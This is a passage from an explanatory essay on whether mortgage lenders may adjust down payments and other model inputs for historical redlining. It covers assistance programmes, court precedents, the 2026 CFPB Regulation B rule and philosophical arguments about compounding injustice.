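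Programmes that don't depend on race have fared better. In May 2026, Bank of America (2026) made its broader Community Homeownership Commitment permanent. It offers a down payment grant of 3% of the price, up to $10,000, in selected areas, and up to $7,500 for closing costs or a lower interest rate. If our buyer qualified, the down payment grant would be $9,000 and lower the loan-to-value ratio from 88% to 85%. The bank's announcement doesn't mention its 2022 programme for Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, so it is unclear whether that one still exists.

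Since 2019 the scheme has granted over $600 million to more than 57,000 buyers, slightly fewer than the 60,000 the bank had hoped to reach by 2025. That comes to about $10,500 each, roughly a quarter of the average amount that rejected Black applicants needed, according to So and colleagues' model. Grants of this size can help people who are close to qualifying, but by their estimates many others would need far more.

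### Whether borrowers who get help repay

There is little public evidence on how well borrowers in special purpose programmes repay, and evidence on other kinds of assistance is mixed. Borrowers from state housing finance agencies, which lend to people with modest incomes, have defaulted less often than similar borrowers with other loans, though lower interest rates were not the main reason.

The consultancy Milliman got a less encouraging result when it modelled loans on a $300,000 house in Wisconsin. It estimated that 93 of 100 buyers with a $270,000 loan would avoid falling 180 days behind on their payments without assistance, compared with 89 of 100 who received $30,000 of down payment assistance. The loan is apparently the same size in both cases, so the assistance would replace the buyers' own $30,000 instead of adding to it. People without savings are more likely to fall behind, which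 may explain the difference.

This doesn't apply to a grant that comes on top of a buyer's savings, because our buyer would still have put in $36,000 and would owe less. But two loans with the same true ratio can carry different risks, so a lender shouldn't assume that a buyer with a $60,000 grant is as safe as one who saved $60,000. If the assistance is a second loan that the buyer has to repay, it lowers the ratio on the first mortgage but not the buyer's total debt.

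The Inspire100 mortgage pilot avoids the problem by not trying to lower the ratio. A group of non-profit and community lenders launched it in 2024 for buyers with little wealth, whatever their race. According to Neal and colleagues, buyers with a credit score of at least 660 can borrow the full price of the house. They need $1,000 of their own and enough savings for one monthly payment, and their debt-to-income ratio can't exceed 45%. They pay no mortgage insurance, and JPMorganChase and a federal fund subsidise the interest rate.

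The lenders knowingly accept a ratio of 100%. If our buyer borrowed all $300,000 and the price fell by 15%, a sale would leave a shortfall of $45,000. But the buyer would also have about $35,000 in the bank. Unlike money in the house, those savings could cover the payments for more than a year after a job loss, so the buyer might never have to sell. Most people the pilot is meant for don't have $35,000, though, and they would face the same shortfall with only a month or so of payments saved.

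## When the historical record is clear enough to justify an adjustment

The lenders in the Inspire100 pilot don't need to know why a buyer has so little wealth. A lender that adjusts a down payment for redlining does, because the right adjustment depends on what past discrimination cost that buyer. Asking whether the historical record is clear enough for this means asking five things:

1. Did discrimination occur?
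2. Who did it?
3. Did it cause today's difference in this input?
4. How large was the effect?
5. Did it reach this applicant?

For redlining, the evidence is very good at the top of this list and poor at the bottom.

### From the FHA's manual to one buyer's savings

The record clearly shows that the FHA discriminated. Its 1938 manual set out the policy, and county records from three cities show that it insured very few mortgages for Black borrowers. The manual matters as much as the number of mortgages, because a low number alone could have resulted from a preference for new and expensive houses.

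Responsibility is harder to assign. The FHA refused to insure, private lenders decided whether to lend without insurance, and developers wrote racial restrictions into deeds. Someone who argues from HOLC's maps may blame the wrong agency even if they are right about the harm. So and colleagues know this objection and defend the maps as a record of how officials and property professionals saw neighbourhoods in the late 1930s. They also treat the decades since as time when the government could have undone the damage. If failing to undo it counts as part of the wrong, the wrong is more recent, but many more people share responsibility for it.

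Nobody has traced families from a refused mortgage to a grandchild's savings, and the causal chain to a debt-to-income ratio or credit record is even longer. The historical record could therefore be clear enough to justify adjusting one input but not another. Estimates of the size of redlining's effect also vary widely depending on the decade studied and the comparison used.

A lender deciding on one application needs to know whether redlining reduced that applicant's savings, which even a perfect estimate of the average loss can't show. Suppose redlining cost 30 of every 100 Black applicants $24,000 each in today's savings and cost the other 70 nothing. The average loss is $7,200. If a lender added $7,200 to all 100 down payments, the total would be right, but 30 people would get $16,800 too little and 70 would get $7,200 that their families never lost. The average would be enough for a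 government budgeting for a compensation programme, which needs only the total of $720,000.

### Families the maps misplace

One test is whether an applicant's grandparents owned a home in an area that HOLC graded D. In the nine northern cities that Fishback and colleagues studied, 92% of homeowners in those areas were white, so most applicants who passed the test would be white too.

An adjustment for everyone from redlined areas would include some white families, which is not necessarily a mistake. If the FHA wouldn't insure a mortgage on a white family's house because Black families lived on the next street, a racial policy cost that family money, and an adjustment for Black applicants only would ignore the loss. But some red areas had hardly any Black residents. Their grades may have reflected old houses and low incomes, or the mapmakers' dislike of immigrants. To tell which white families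 lost out through discrimination, a researcher would have to find out why each area got its grade.

The test would also miss many Black families. In 1940 about three-quarters of Black Americans lived in the South, many of them in the countryside, where HOLC drew no maps. A family that moved from rural Mississippi to Chicago in 1950 had no 1930s address on a HOLC map, but the FHA's rules still helped keep it out of the new suburbs. A few Black families did get FHA insurance, including some in Baltimore's Morgan Park.

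The cleanest study of the maps' effects compares mapped cities with cities too small for HOLC to map, but the FHA's manual applied in both. A Black family in a city of 35,000 therefore belongs to the comparison group without redlining maps, even if the FHA had refused to insure its house.

Evanston's rule uses residence and ancestry instead of the redlining maps. It works because one city is addressing what happened within its own borders. A national lender would need a similar history for every place its applicants' families had lived.

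### What courts have asked of governments

US courts have considered similar questions since the 1970s, mostly in cases about governments that wanted to favour minority applicants. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause limits how governments can classify people by race. A racial classification must survive strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest.

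In the 1978 *Bakke* case, a medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority students argued partly that it was making up for past discrimination. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) recounts that the school was fairly new and couldn't point to any discrimination of its own. Justice Powell dismissed discrimination by society in general as a vague injury, "ageless in its reach into the past".

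The Supreme Court developed the standard of proof in two later cases. In *Wygant* (1986), a Michigan school board had laid off white teachers while keeping minority teachers with less seniority. The Court struck down the layoffs. Under the leading opinion, a public employer needs a strong basis in evidence that a remedy is necessary, and general societal discrimination is not enough.

In *Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the standard to construction in Richmond, Virginia. The city required its main contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. Half of Richmond's residents were Black, but minority-owned businesses had won less than 1% of its main construction contracts. The Court still struck the plan down, because the right comparison was with the number of minority-owned businesses qualified to do the work, which Richmond didn't know.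 The plan also covered groups such as Aleuts, though the city had no evidence of discrimination against them.

After *Croson*, governments began to commission disparity studies, which compare minority-owned businesses' share of contracts with their share of qualified businesses. If minority-owned businesses make up 10% of qualified businesses but win 4% of contracts, the government has a gap to investigate. Regressions and testimony can then help rule out explanations other than discrimination.

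A disparity study that compares equally qualified mortgage applicants leaves out any harm that past discrimination did to their qualifications. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, such a study would support a remedy for some or all of the 2 percentage points of the denial gap that remained after controls, but it would not measure redlining's part in the other 7.

Courts have also scrutinised the quality of the studies. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme that gave minority contractors' bids a price advantage. Ho and Xiang stress that the court objected to weak disparity studies, not to price adjustments themselves.

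The standard also sets no fixed time limit. Ho and Xiang think a government can go back as far as it can show a link between past discrimination and present gaps, but courts can decide that the link no longer exists. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that a Kentucky school district's segregated past couldn't justify using race to assign pupils, because a judge had already found the effects of segregation gone and lifted the district's desegregation order.

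### After the Harvard ruling

In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure and that their programmes had no logical end point. The majority wrote that, outside higher education, the Court had accepted only two interests as strong enough to justify the use of race. One was remedying specific, identified past discrimination that broke the law. The other was preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

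The ruling left the standard from *Wygant* and *Croson* in place but closed off the main alternative, arguing for diversity. It also made the standard sound stricter. The FHA's conduct is easy to identify, but a court would have to decide whether it broke the law. The Supreme Court first struck down segregation by the federal government on constitutional grounds in 1954, sixteen years after the FHA's 1938 manual. A judge could still conclude that the Constitution had forbidden the policy all along, whatever officials believed at the time.

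Lower courts soon applied the ruling to business programmes. In July 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee barred the Small Business Administration from presuming that owners from certain racial groups were disadvantaged when admitting them to a contracting programme. The government had relied on national disparities instead of identifying specific discrimination to remedy. Owners who had relied on the presumption then had to describe how discrimination had affected them personally. Mortgage applicants could in principle do the same, but few know why a lender rejected their grandparents in the 1940s.

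These cases bind governments, while private lenders are subject to civil rights statutes, including the credit and housing laws. Ho and Xiang note, however, that much of the case law under such statutes mirrors the constitutional cases.

### Correcting only for the lender's own discrimination

Ho and Xiang wrote before the Harvard ruling, but their proposal relies on the part of the law that survived it. They think most methods for making algorithms fairer, including normalising inputs across groups, legally resemble the University of Michigan's old admissions system, which gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck that system down in 2003. The contracting cases are more promising, in their view, because they allow a government to set a numerical remedy if it can justify the number.

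The size of the adjustment should match the discrimination for which the decision-maker itself was responsible. For example, if a university found that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for adding 20 points back.

This would let a lender calculate how much of a gap to remove, which it can't do by matching ranks across groups. Suppose Black applicants to a bank typically have $24,000 less to put down than white applicants, and researchers find that the bank's own past refusals account for 5% of this gap and the FHA's policies for 25%. Under Ho and Xiang's rule, the bank could add back the $1,200 it caused, but not the $6,000 the FHA caused. For our buyer with $36,000 to put down, the loan-to-value ratio would fall from 88% to 87.6%.

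For many lenders, even the 5% would be zero. Rocket Mortgage, one of the largest, was founded in 1985. The rule would also, oddly, give a lender with a history of discrimination more freedom to help the same applicant than a lender without one.

Ho and Xiang accept that the rule could leave many wrongs without a remedy, and mention two ways to extend it. A company can sometimes inherit liability for discrimination by a company it takes over, so a bank that absorbed a 1940s lender might be liable for that lender's refusals to lend. And *Croson* suggested that a city could act if it had been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market, for example by paying contractors who shut out minority businesses.

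Fannie Mae fits the description of a passive participant better than most. It began in 1938 as a federal agency that bought FHA-insured mortgages, so it helped finance loans that the FHA had selected partly by race. But the idea of a passive participant concerned a government that wanted to remedy private discrimination, and a court would have to stretch it to cover a private company remedying discrimination by the government.

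The FHA itself fits the rule best. It still insures mortgages and sets the rules for its own underwriting software, so it could correct for its own past conduct without taking responsibility for anyone else's. But its neighbourhood ratings are gone, so it would have to reconstruct much of the evidence from county archives.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim doubts that governments would offer evidence of their own discrimination, since it could expose them to lawsuits. Courts also require proof of a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal results, and motives become harder to prove as time passes. The FHA's motive is easier to prove than most agencies' because the FHA printed it in a manual. It is harder to prove how much of today's gap the policy caused.

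### Settlements with named lenders

Modern redlining cases involve lenders that are still in business or were until recently. In January 2023 City National Bank agreed to a settlement of more than $31 million with the Justice Department, which accused it of avoiding Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles County from 2017 to at least 2020. According to the department, other banks received more than six times as many applications from those neighbourhoods each year as City National did. City National had opened only one branch there in twenty years. The bank said it disagreed with the allegations.

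Compared with the record against the FHA, a settlement like this is stronger on some points and weaker on others:

| | FHA redlining | City National settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Did discrimination occur? | Yes, the FHA wrote it into its manual | The government said so, the bank disagreed, and no court decided |
| Who did it? | The FHA, with help from lenders, builders and estate agents | One named bank |
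| Did it cause today's gap in down payments? | Plausibly, over two or three generations | Perhaps for people who couldn't buy in those years |
| How large was the effect? | Estimates vary widely | Nobody measured it for individual borrowers |
| Did it reach this applicant? | Only a family history could show it | Hard to tell, because many of the people affected never applied |

Even events this recent could have had a large effect on people's wealth, because house prices can change quickly. Someone who failed to buy a $300,000 house in 2019 would have missed a gain of $90,000 if its price rose by 30% over the next few years. Still, the Justice Department's comparison shows that other banks were taking applications in the same neighbourhoods, so some of the people City National ignored probably borrowed elsewhere.

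Most of the settlement money, at least $29.5 million, was for subsidising loans in the neighbourhoods concerned. The bank didn't have to change anyone's figures. Although the case covered only one lender, one county and a few years, the government chose places to help and did not try to work out which families had lost what.

Trident Mortgage had already stopped taking applications when it settled a redlining case in the Philadelphia area in 2022, so it had to pay another lender to offer the subsidised loans. Under Ho and Xiang's rule, that lender would have no discrimination of its own to correct.

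### Corrections that may not need a record

Kim thinks Ho and Xiang should have asked whether a lender is discriminating in favour of Black applicants before asking whether it can justify doing so. Designers can pay attention to race without treating any individual differently because of it, and in that case they need no historical record to justify what they do.

Some of the precedents come from employment law. A federal appeals court found that an employer could advertise a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool, even though a white man who wanted the job then faced more competition. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after too few minority candidates had done well. But it also said that an employer may consider race when it designs a test, to give everyone a fair opportunity. The firefighters had spent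 months preparing for an exam the city had announced, whereas mortgage applicants don't study for a particular version of a lender's model.

Kim's other argument is based on how people build models. A designer must choose the data, label, algorithm and inputs, and several models can perform equally well yet give many individuals different results. In one experiment, removing one person from the training data changed the result for someone else surprisingly often. A white applicant rejected by the final model therefore can't easily show that some correct model, built without regard to race, would have approved the loan.

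That argument is persuasive for small choices between equally good models, but weaker when a lender already has a working model and changes its inputs in one direction for one group. Anyone can run the model with and without the change and see whose results differ.

Kim's reasoning best protects changes to mortgage models that correct measurement. Looking for rent payments that a credit file omits, checking doubtful appraisals and training on defaults instead of biased past approvals would improve the process for everyone. The protection is less certain for methods that use race in training but not in decisions, such as Pope and Sydnor's averaging. Kim thinks designers can better defend these methods by giving a substantive reason for each change, such as an unreliable input. Kim also argues that a model could lawfully give an input different weights for different groups if it predicts differently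 for them, though many lawyers would disagree.

This argument offers little support for adding $15,000 to every Black buyer's down payment. Kim considers it likely that courts would reject methods that transform people's scores by race until the groups' results are proportional, and matching down payments across groups comes close to that. So the corrections that don't need a historical record are mostly those for inputs measured with bias, and adjusting an accurate figure for redlining would still need one.

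Kim's article predates the Harvard ruling, which did not settle what counts as a racial classification in a model. In 2023 a federal appeals court gave Kim's view some support by upholding race-blind admissions rules at a Virginia high school, even though the school board had adopted them partly to make the school more diverse. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

### Many imperfect studies and the wrongs that left no maps

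So and colleagues present their study of D-graded neighbourhoods as one of many that support the claim that housing discrimination caused the racial wealth gap, not as proof of it. They think that together the studies justify moving beyond ordinary fairness methods.

Several imperfect studies are stronger evidence together if they don't share the same weakness. If three studies each have a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is under 3% if their weaknesses are unrelated, but still 30% if they share one weakness. The studies of HOLC's boundaries share a weakness, because their results could all reflect what the mapmakers already knew about each neighbourhood. The comparison of mapped and unmapped cities has different weaknesses, and so do the county loan records. Together, these sources make it very likely that federal policy harmed some neighbourhoods and the families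 in them. They don't agree on the amount of harm, and more boundary studies won't establish it for our buyer's family.

That may be enough to plan reparations, since a city can decide to spend $10 million without knowing each family's loss. A court would want much more evidence from a lender that used race to change individual figures.

The drawback of demanding better documents is that it favours the victims of wrongs that somebody wrote down. Because HOLC's maps survive, researchers have spent years measuring the effects of the agency that lent more fairly. Redlining is also easier to document than what Derenoncourt and colleagues consider the main cause of the wealth gap, which is how little Black families owned at Emancipation, since no record shows what each of today's applicants would otherwise have inherited.

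So and colleagues give the example of federal land grants. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave out more than 240 million acres, mostly to white people. The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 was meant to help people freed from slavery, but much of the land was poor, many couldn't afford the application fee, and white violence kept others away. The archives contain the claims that succeeded, but much less about people who were too afraid to make one.

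A strict demand for documents would reward an agency for destroying them. In ordinary lawsuits, a court can sometimes let a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that got rid of it. A similar assumption might be fair in a claim against the FHA, but it would be hard to hold a lender founded in 1985 responsible for files the FHA destroyed.

Researchers can sometimes replace lost evidence with other records, as Fishback and his co-authors did with county loan records. County archives also hold deeds with racial restrictions, and censuses can link families to addresses. Gathering these records is slow, but they would be a better basis for compensation than treating a HOLC grade as proof of a loss.

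### Whether using the figure makes the wrong worse

Hellman, a legal philosopher, asks for much less proof than the courts do. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) argues that a decision-maker has a moral reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if somebody else committed it. A lender compounds an injustice if its reason for acting is the injustice or its immediate effects, and its action deepens the harm.

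In Hellman's mortgage example, employers have passed over a man called Darnell because of his race, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender then turns him down because of his income. The lender isn't to blame for his low wages, but its refusal would add to the harm. Using his credit history, health and marital status instead might not help, because discrimination could have affected those too.

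The idea goes back to a 1969 ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. Hellman (2017) discusses the ruling in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*. Seniority in a case like that is a biased-world input because the years of service are accurate, but past exclusion helped determine who has them. A down payment is closely similar, except that the lender usually played no part in the original exclusion.

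Hellman thinks a decision-maker needs only a well-founded supposition that injustice produced a figure. It should act on the best evidence available, and the more likely the injustice, the stronger the reason not to use the figure. If there is a 30% chance that redlining reduced our buyer's savings, the lender has some reason to discount the $36,000, but a weaker one than if it were certain. Public policy may call for more certainty. Hellman also accepts that other reasons, such as the risk of default, can outweigh the reason to discount a figure, and that discounting may help only applicants who fall just short.

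Redlining is a harder case than Darnell's because employers discriminated against Darnell himself, whereas the FHA refused our buyer's grandparents. To apply the principle, we would have to count the buyer as a victim too, and treat savings two generations later as an immediate effect of the refusal. Hellman's definition doesn't clearly allow either.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He discusses a shop that opens near a competitor struggling after a robbery. If the owner chose the moment because of the robbery, that may be exploitation. But if the owner opens shops wherever there is unmet demand, Eidelson doesn't think the owner owes the competitor any special favour. Similarly, a lender that looks at savings would do so even in a world without discrimination, so it isn't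 using the injustice against anyone. He suspects that our unease comes from other things, such as seeing new burdens fall on people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. That concern would apply equally to a buyer who lost $24,000 in a fire.

Eidelson's test gives different results for down payments and location. A down payment protects a lender against falling prices, whatever the history behind it. An address in an old red area may predict slow price growth partly because the FHA once refused to insure houses there, so a lender that relies on it comes closer to using redlining itself. Eidelson's reply therefore defends the use of down payments better than the use of location.

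Eidelson still thinks lenders and employers should sometimes depart from accurate predictions, but for a reason that doesn't depend on history. When wealth and opportunity follow racial lines, people come to treat race as a sign of ability or reliability. Those they misjudge may stop investing in skills that nobody will reward, which seems to confirm the stereotype. Because friends and relatives are often of the same race, one person's bad luck also leaves others with fewer contacts and less help. Eidelson calls this patterned inequality, and says the case for reducing it would be just as strong if no past wrongdoing had caused it.

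On this view, a lender has to show that its policy will do some good, but it doesn't have to prove what happened in 1938. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria to lend to more disadvantaged applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If these applicants end up worse off, the stricter criteria were better, even though they produced a larger racial gap in lending.

Eidelson also mentions a way to pursue this aim without falsifying any figures. The lender keeps its best estimate of each applicant's risk but changes how it uses the estimate, for instance by setting a different cutoff for a disadvantaged group. Our buyer's ratio would stay at 88% and the predicted risk would not change, but the bank would accept a little more risk. This is the kind of rule US courts most readily reject, because it openly sets different standards by race. The moral argument for it is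 therefore the hardest to act on legally, even though it needs the least historical evidence.

### Leaving redress to the government

Many people would prefer lenders to predict repayment as well as they can and leave redress to the government. The government ran the FHA, can spread the cost over all taxpayers, and can compensate people who don't want a mortgage. A loan on easier terms is also poor compensation, because the borrower has to repay it.

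Competition strengthens the case for requiring an adjustment by law. Hellman discusses an insurer that decides not to charge victims of domestic abuse more for life insurance, although they are more likely to die. If its rivals keep charging by risk, the insurer may lose its other customers to them, so protecting the victims may require a law that binds every insurer. A lender that accepted extra losses for the sake of justice would have the same problem.

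The law normally forbids lenders to use race, even where it would make predictions more accurate. Similarly, in 1978 the Supreme Court stopped an employer from making women pay more into its pension plan, although women live longer on average. The law therefore already requires companies to give up some accuracy for the sake of equal treatment. The disagreement is over whether it should also require them to make up for past unequal treatment.

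The other objection is that the government may never act. As So and colleagues point out, Congress had not even passed a bill to study reparations. In 2026 the federal government went to court to stop Evanston's payments. This is a good reason to put pressure on the government, but it doesn't help a lender work out what a family lost or make an 88% loan safer.

The argument for leaving redress to the government applies only to accurate figures, such as the $36,000. Even a lender that cares only about risk should want to correct a low appraisal or a missing rent record.

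### Whether knowing the history changes people's minds

If disagreements about adjusting for past discrimination came mainly from ignorance of history, teaching people that history should reduce them. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,193 US residents in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. Roughly half read about an algorithm that helps companies decide whom to interview, and the rest read about one that helps courts decide whom to release on bail. Depending on the version, the algorithm treated similar people from all groups equally, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged ones. A control version didn't say how the algorithm treated different groups.

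Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that employers or courts had long discriminated against certain groups and still did. Reading them had no significant effect on participants' opinions of any of the algorithms.

In both experiments, people on average preferred the algorithm that treated everyone equally. For hiring, they rated the one that favoured marginalised groups second and the one that favoured privileged groups last. More liberal participants trusted and supported the algorithm favouring marginalised groups more, while conservatives considered it about as unfair as the one favouring privileged groups. For bail, participants overall rated these two algorithms about equally badly. Opinions on bail divided more clearly by race, with non-white participants more positive than white ones about favouring marginalised groups.

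Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree because they have different ideas about who is marginalised. That can only partly explain the disagreement, since about 82% of participants named racial minorities when asked which groups had been historically marginalised in their country. Many of them must accept that discrimination happened and still reject this way of making up for it.

The experiments didn't cover lending, and the two paragraphs named no particular group, agency or loss. The algorithm also gave an advantage to whole groups. Someone who objects to that might feel differently about repaying $24,000 to a family that could show the FHA's refusal in its own records.

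## What US law allows and what lenders do

A bank could break the law by changing our buyer's figures to make up for the lost $24,000, even if it accepted every moral argument for doing so. Mortgage lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, and many states have their own laws. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B sets out what the credit act requires. In 2026 the CFPB rewrote parts of the regulation that dated from the 1970s.

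### The rule of April 2026

From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A lender could justify a policy that caused a disparity only if the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity.

The CFPB removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the credit act prohibits only disparate treatment. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special purpose credit programmes. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to its proposal, and adopted it unchanged.

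The bureau's main argument rests on the wording of the credit act. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the bureau sees no reference to effects in that phrase. Regulators in the 1970s had relied instead on congressional committee reports, including one in which the committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a creditor's practices.

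The bureau's position is harder to reconcile with the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages. That section doesn't mention effects either, and its wording is close to the credit act's, yet in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the section belongs to a statute that mentions effects elsewhere, and that it contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court explained its reading of the section so briefly that it is unclear whether the Court would agree.

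Lower courts haven't settled whether the credit act covers disparate impact. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, without analysing its text, and two more have assumed so without deciding. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well accept it.

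The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that test lending models for bias sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the credit act to intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. The two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely.

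The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in that state, announced on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if the challengers win, lenders that followed the rule in the meantime should be fairly safe under the credit act, which protects those who relied in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down.

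### Disparate impact outside the credit act

The CFPB has no authority over the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage applicants can still use the Act to challenge a neutral practice. If a group of Black applicants challenged a bank's limit on loan-to-value ratios, they would have to show that the limit itself causes a racial gap in approvals. The bank would answer, correctly, that it loses more on defaults when down payments are small. The applicants would then need to identify an alternative that serves the bank's purpose with a smaller gap.

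Adjusting the down payment for past discrimination would probably fail as an alternative, because it would hide the losses the limit is meant to control. Getting a second valuation when an appraisal looks doubtful would have a much better chance, because it would make the bank's estimates more accurate. So even where disparate impact law applies in full, it gives lenders a reason to correct inputs distorted by biased measurement but little reason to change accurate ones.

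The federal government is currently unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", and the policy applies to HUD, which enforces the Fair Housing Act. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and people who believe a lender discriminated against them can sue without HUD's help.

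States can go further than federal law. New Jersey adopted a rule on disparate impact in December 2025 that covers home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, sued to block it on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes the association's objections:

- A challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that the gap is large.
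- The lender has to prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed. The association says this reverses the federal approach, which leaves the challenger to find one.
- The safest way to comply is to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

The last objection is the most serious for a lender that wants to narrow its gaps, but it applies mainly to corrections that treat applicants differently by race. A lender can also narrow a gap by counting everyone's rent payments or choosing a different model for all applicants.

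The rule's new definition of discouragement matters more for present-day redlining than for models. Regulation B's official commentary used to cover "acts or practices" that might discourage people from applying because of race. The new version covers only words and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment. According to Rouzer, the old provision stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding Black communities when opening branches or advertising. A bank like City National, which the government accused of avoiding Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, would now be harder to pursue under this part of the regulation. The government could still try to prove that a bank stayed away because of race.

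### What a lender may do to its model

Regulation B is clearest about using race as an input, which it prohibits even if a risk model with race in it would predict defaults more accurately for every group. A credit scoring system may use age, provided it doesn't count an older applicant's age against them, but the official commentary adds that "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable".

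It also rules out most ways of normalising a down payment by race, whether by matching ranks or adding a flat amount, because they require the lender to use the buyer's race in the decision.

Averaging over race, as Pope and Sydnor propose, is harder to classify because it uses race in training the model but not in individual decisions. It is unclear whether the regulation allows this, and many lenders are unwilling to test it. A lawyer at one bank told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can factor demographics into building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues believe lenders overestimate the legal risk.

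Lenders also use race to test models after building them. Mortgage lenders ask applicants for their race because of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Other lenders generally have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. During the consultation on the 2026 rule, several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using such estimates to check for discrimination. The bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

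The rule therefore doesn't ban testing, but the bureau's explanation of it may make lenders nervous about acting on the results. The bureau is concerned that lenders who look for unintended gaps and then change their policies to close them may be balancing outcomes by race.

The new text on proxies adds to the uncertainty. Under it, neutral criteria can still be illegal if they stand in for race and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". This wording covers attempts to help a group as well as to harm it.

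A bank probably takes little legal risk by dropping the applicant's county from its model if the county adds almost nothing to accuracy but widens the racial gap in approvals. The bank still treats everyone with the same remaining figures alike, and it is hard to call a missing input a proxy for race. Choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models is similar, especially if the bank can also give a reason unrelated to race, such as a poorly measured input in the model it rejected.

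Now suppose the bank gives extra points to applicants whose grandparents lived in an area that HOLC graded D, because it hopes to approve more Black applicants. The criterion doesn't use race, and many of those who benefit will be white, but the bank's purpose could make it illegal. An adjustment for redlining based on old maps is therefore legally risky even if applicants of any race can qualify.

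Corrections to inputs that were measured with bias are much easier to defend legally, because the lender doesn't need to know anyone's race. Automated valuation models have their own rule, which six federal agencies adopted in 2024 and which took effect in October 2025. It requires mortgage lenders that use these models to have controls that ensure confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data and conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with non-discrimination law. But it sets no maximum error and prescribes no test for racial bias, so each lender has to decide how much worse a model may perform in Black neighbourhoods.

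### Credit programmes under the new rule

Special purpose credit programmes used to be the clearest legal way for a lender to take race into account. The 2026 rule ended that for commercial lenders:

| | Before 21 July 2026 | Since 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traits a programme may require | Any protected trait, including race and sex | Religion, marital status, age or public assistance income, but not race, colour, national origin or sex |
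| What borrowers would get without the programme | Probably no credit, or credit on worse terms | No credit |
| Alternatives that ignore protected traits | The lender didn't have to rule them out | The lender must explain why they wouldn't work |
| Evidence about each borrower | None | If the programme requires a protected trait, evidence that the borrower would otherwise get no credit because of it |

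The requirement in the second row excludes programmes that only lower the interest rate for people who could already get a mortgage. The requirement in the last row may be impossible to meet. Consumer groups pointed out that a lender would in effect have to state that it would otherwise have refused each borrower for a reason such as their religion, which is illegal. NCLC, the consumer law group whose lawyers are helping to bring the second lawsuit, concludes that the rule practically eliminates these programmes for commercial lenders.

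In June, the CFPB withdrew its 2020 guidance on setting up such programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026). The bureau considered the guidance "now outdated" because of the new rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

Several commenters defended the programmes by describing how the FHA and other agencies had shut Black families out of home ownership. In its reasons, the CFPB accepts that credit discrimination was once sometimes official policy, but thinks fifty years of laws against it have reshaped the market. It found no evidence of any credit market where, without these programmes, people would be unable to get credit because of their race. It argues that a programme doesn't need to use race to help people whom lenders refuse for other reasons.

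On this view, a lender that turned our buyer down would be rejecting a small down payment, regardless of why it was small. A programme could therefore help our buyer without considering race, for example by offering grants to anyone with low savings. But it might not repair as much of the damage from redlining as a targeted programme would, since much of the money would go to families that redlining never affected.

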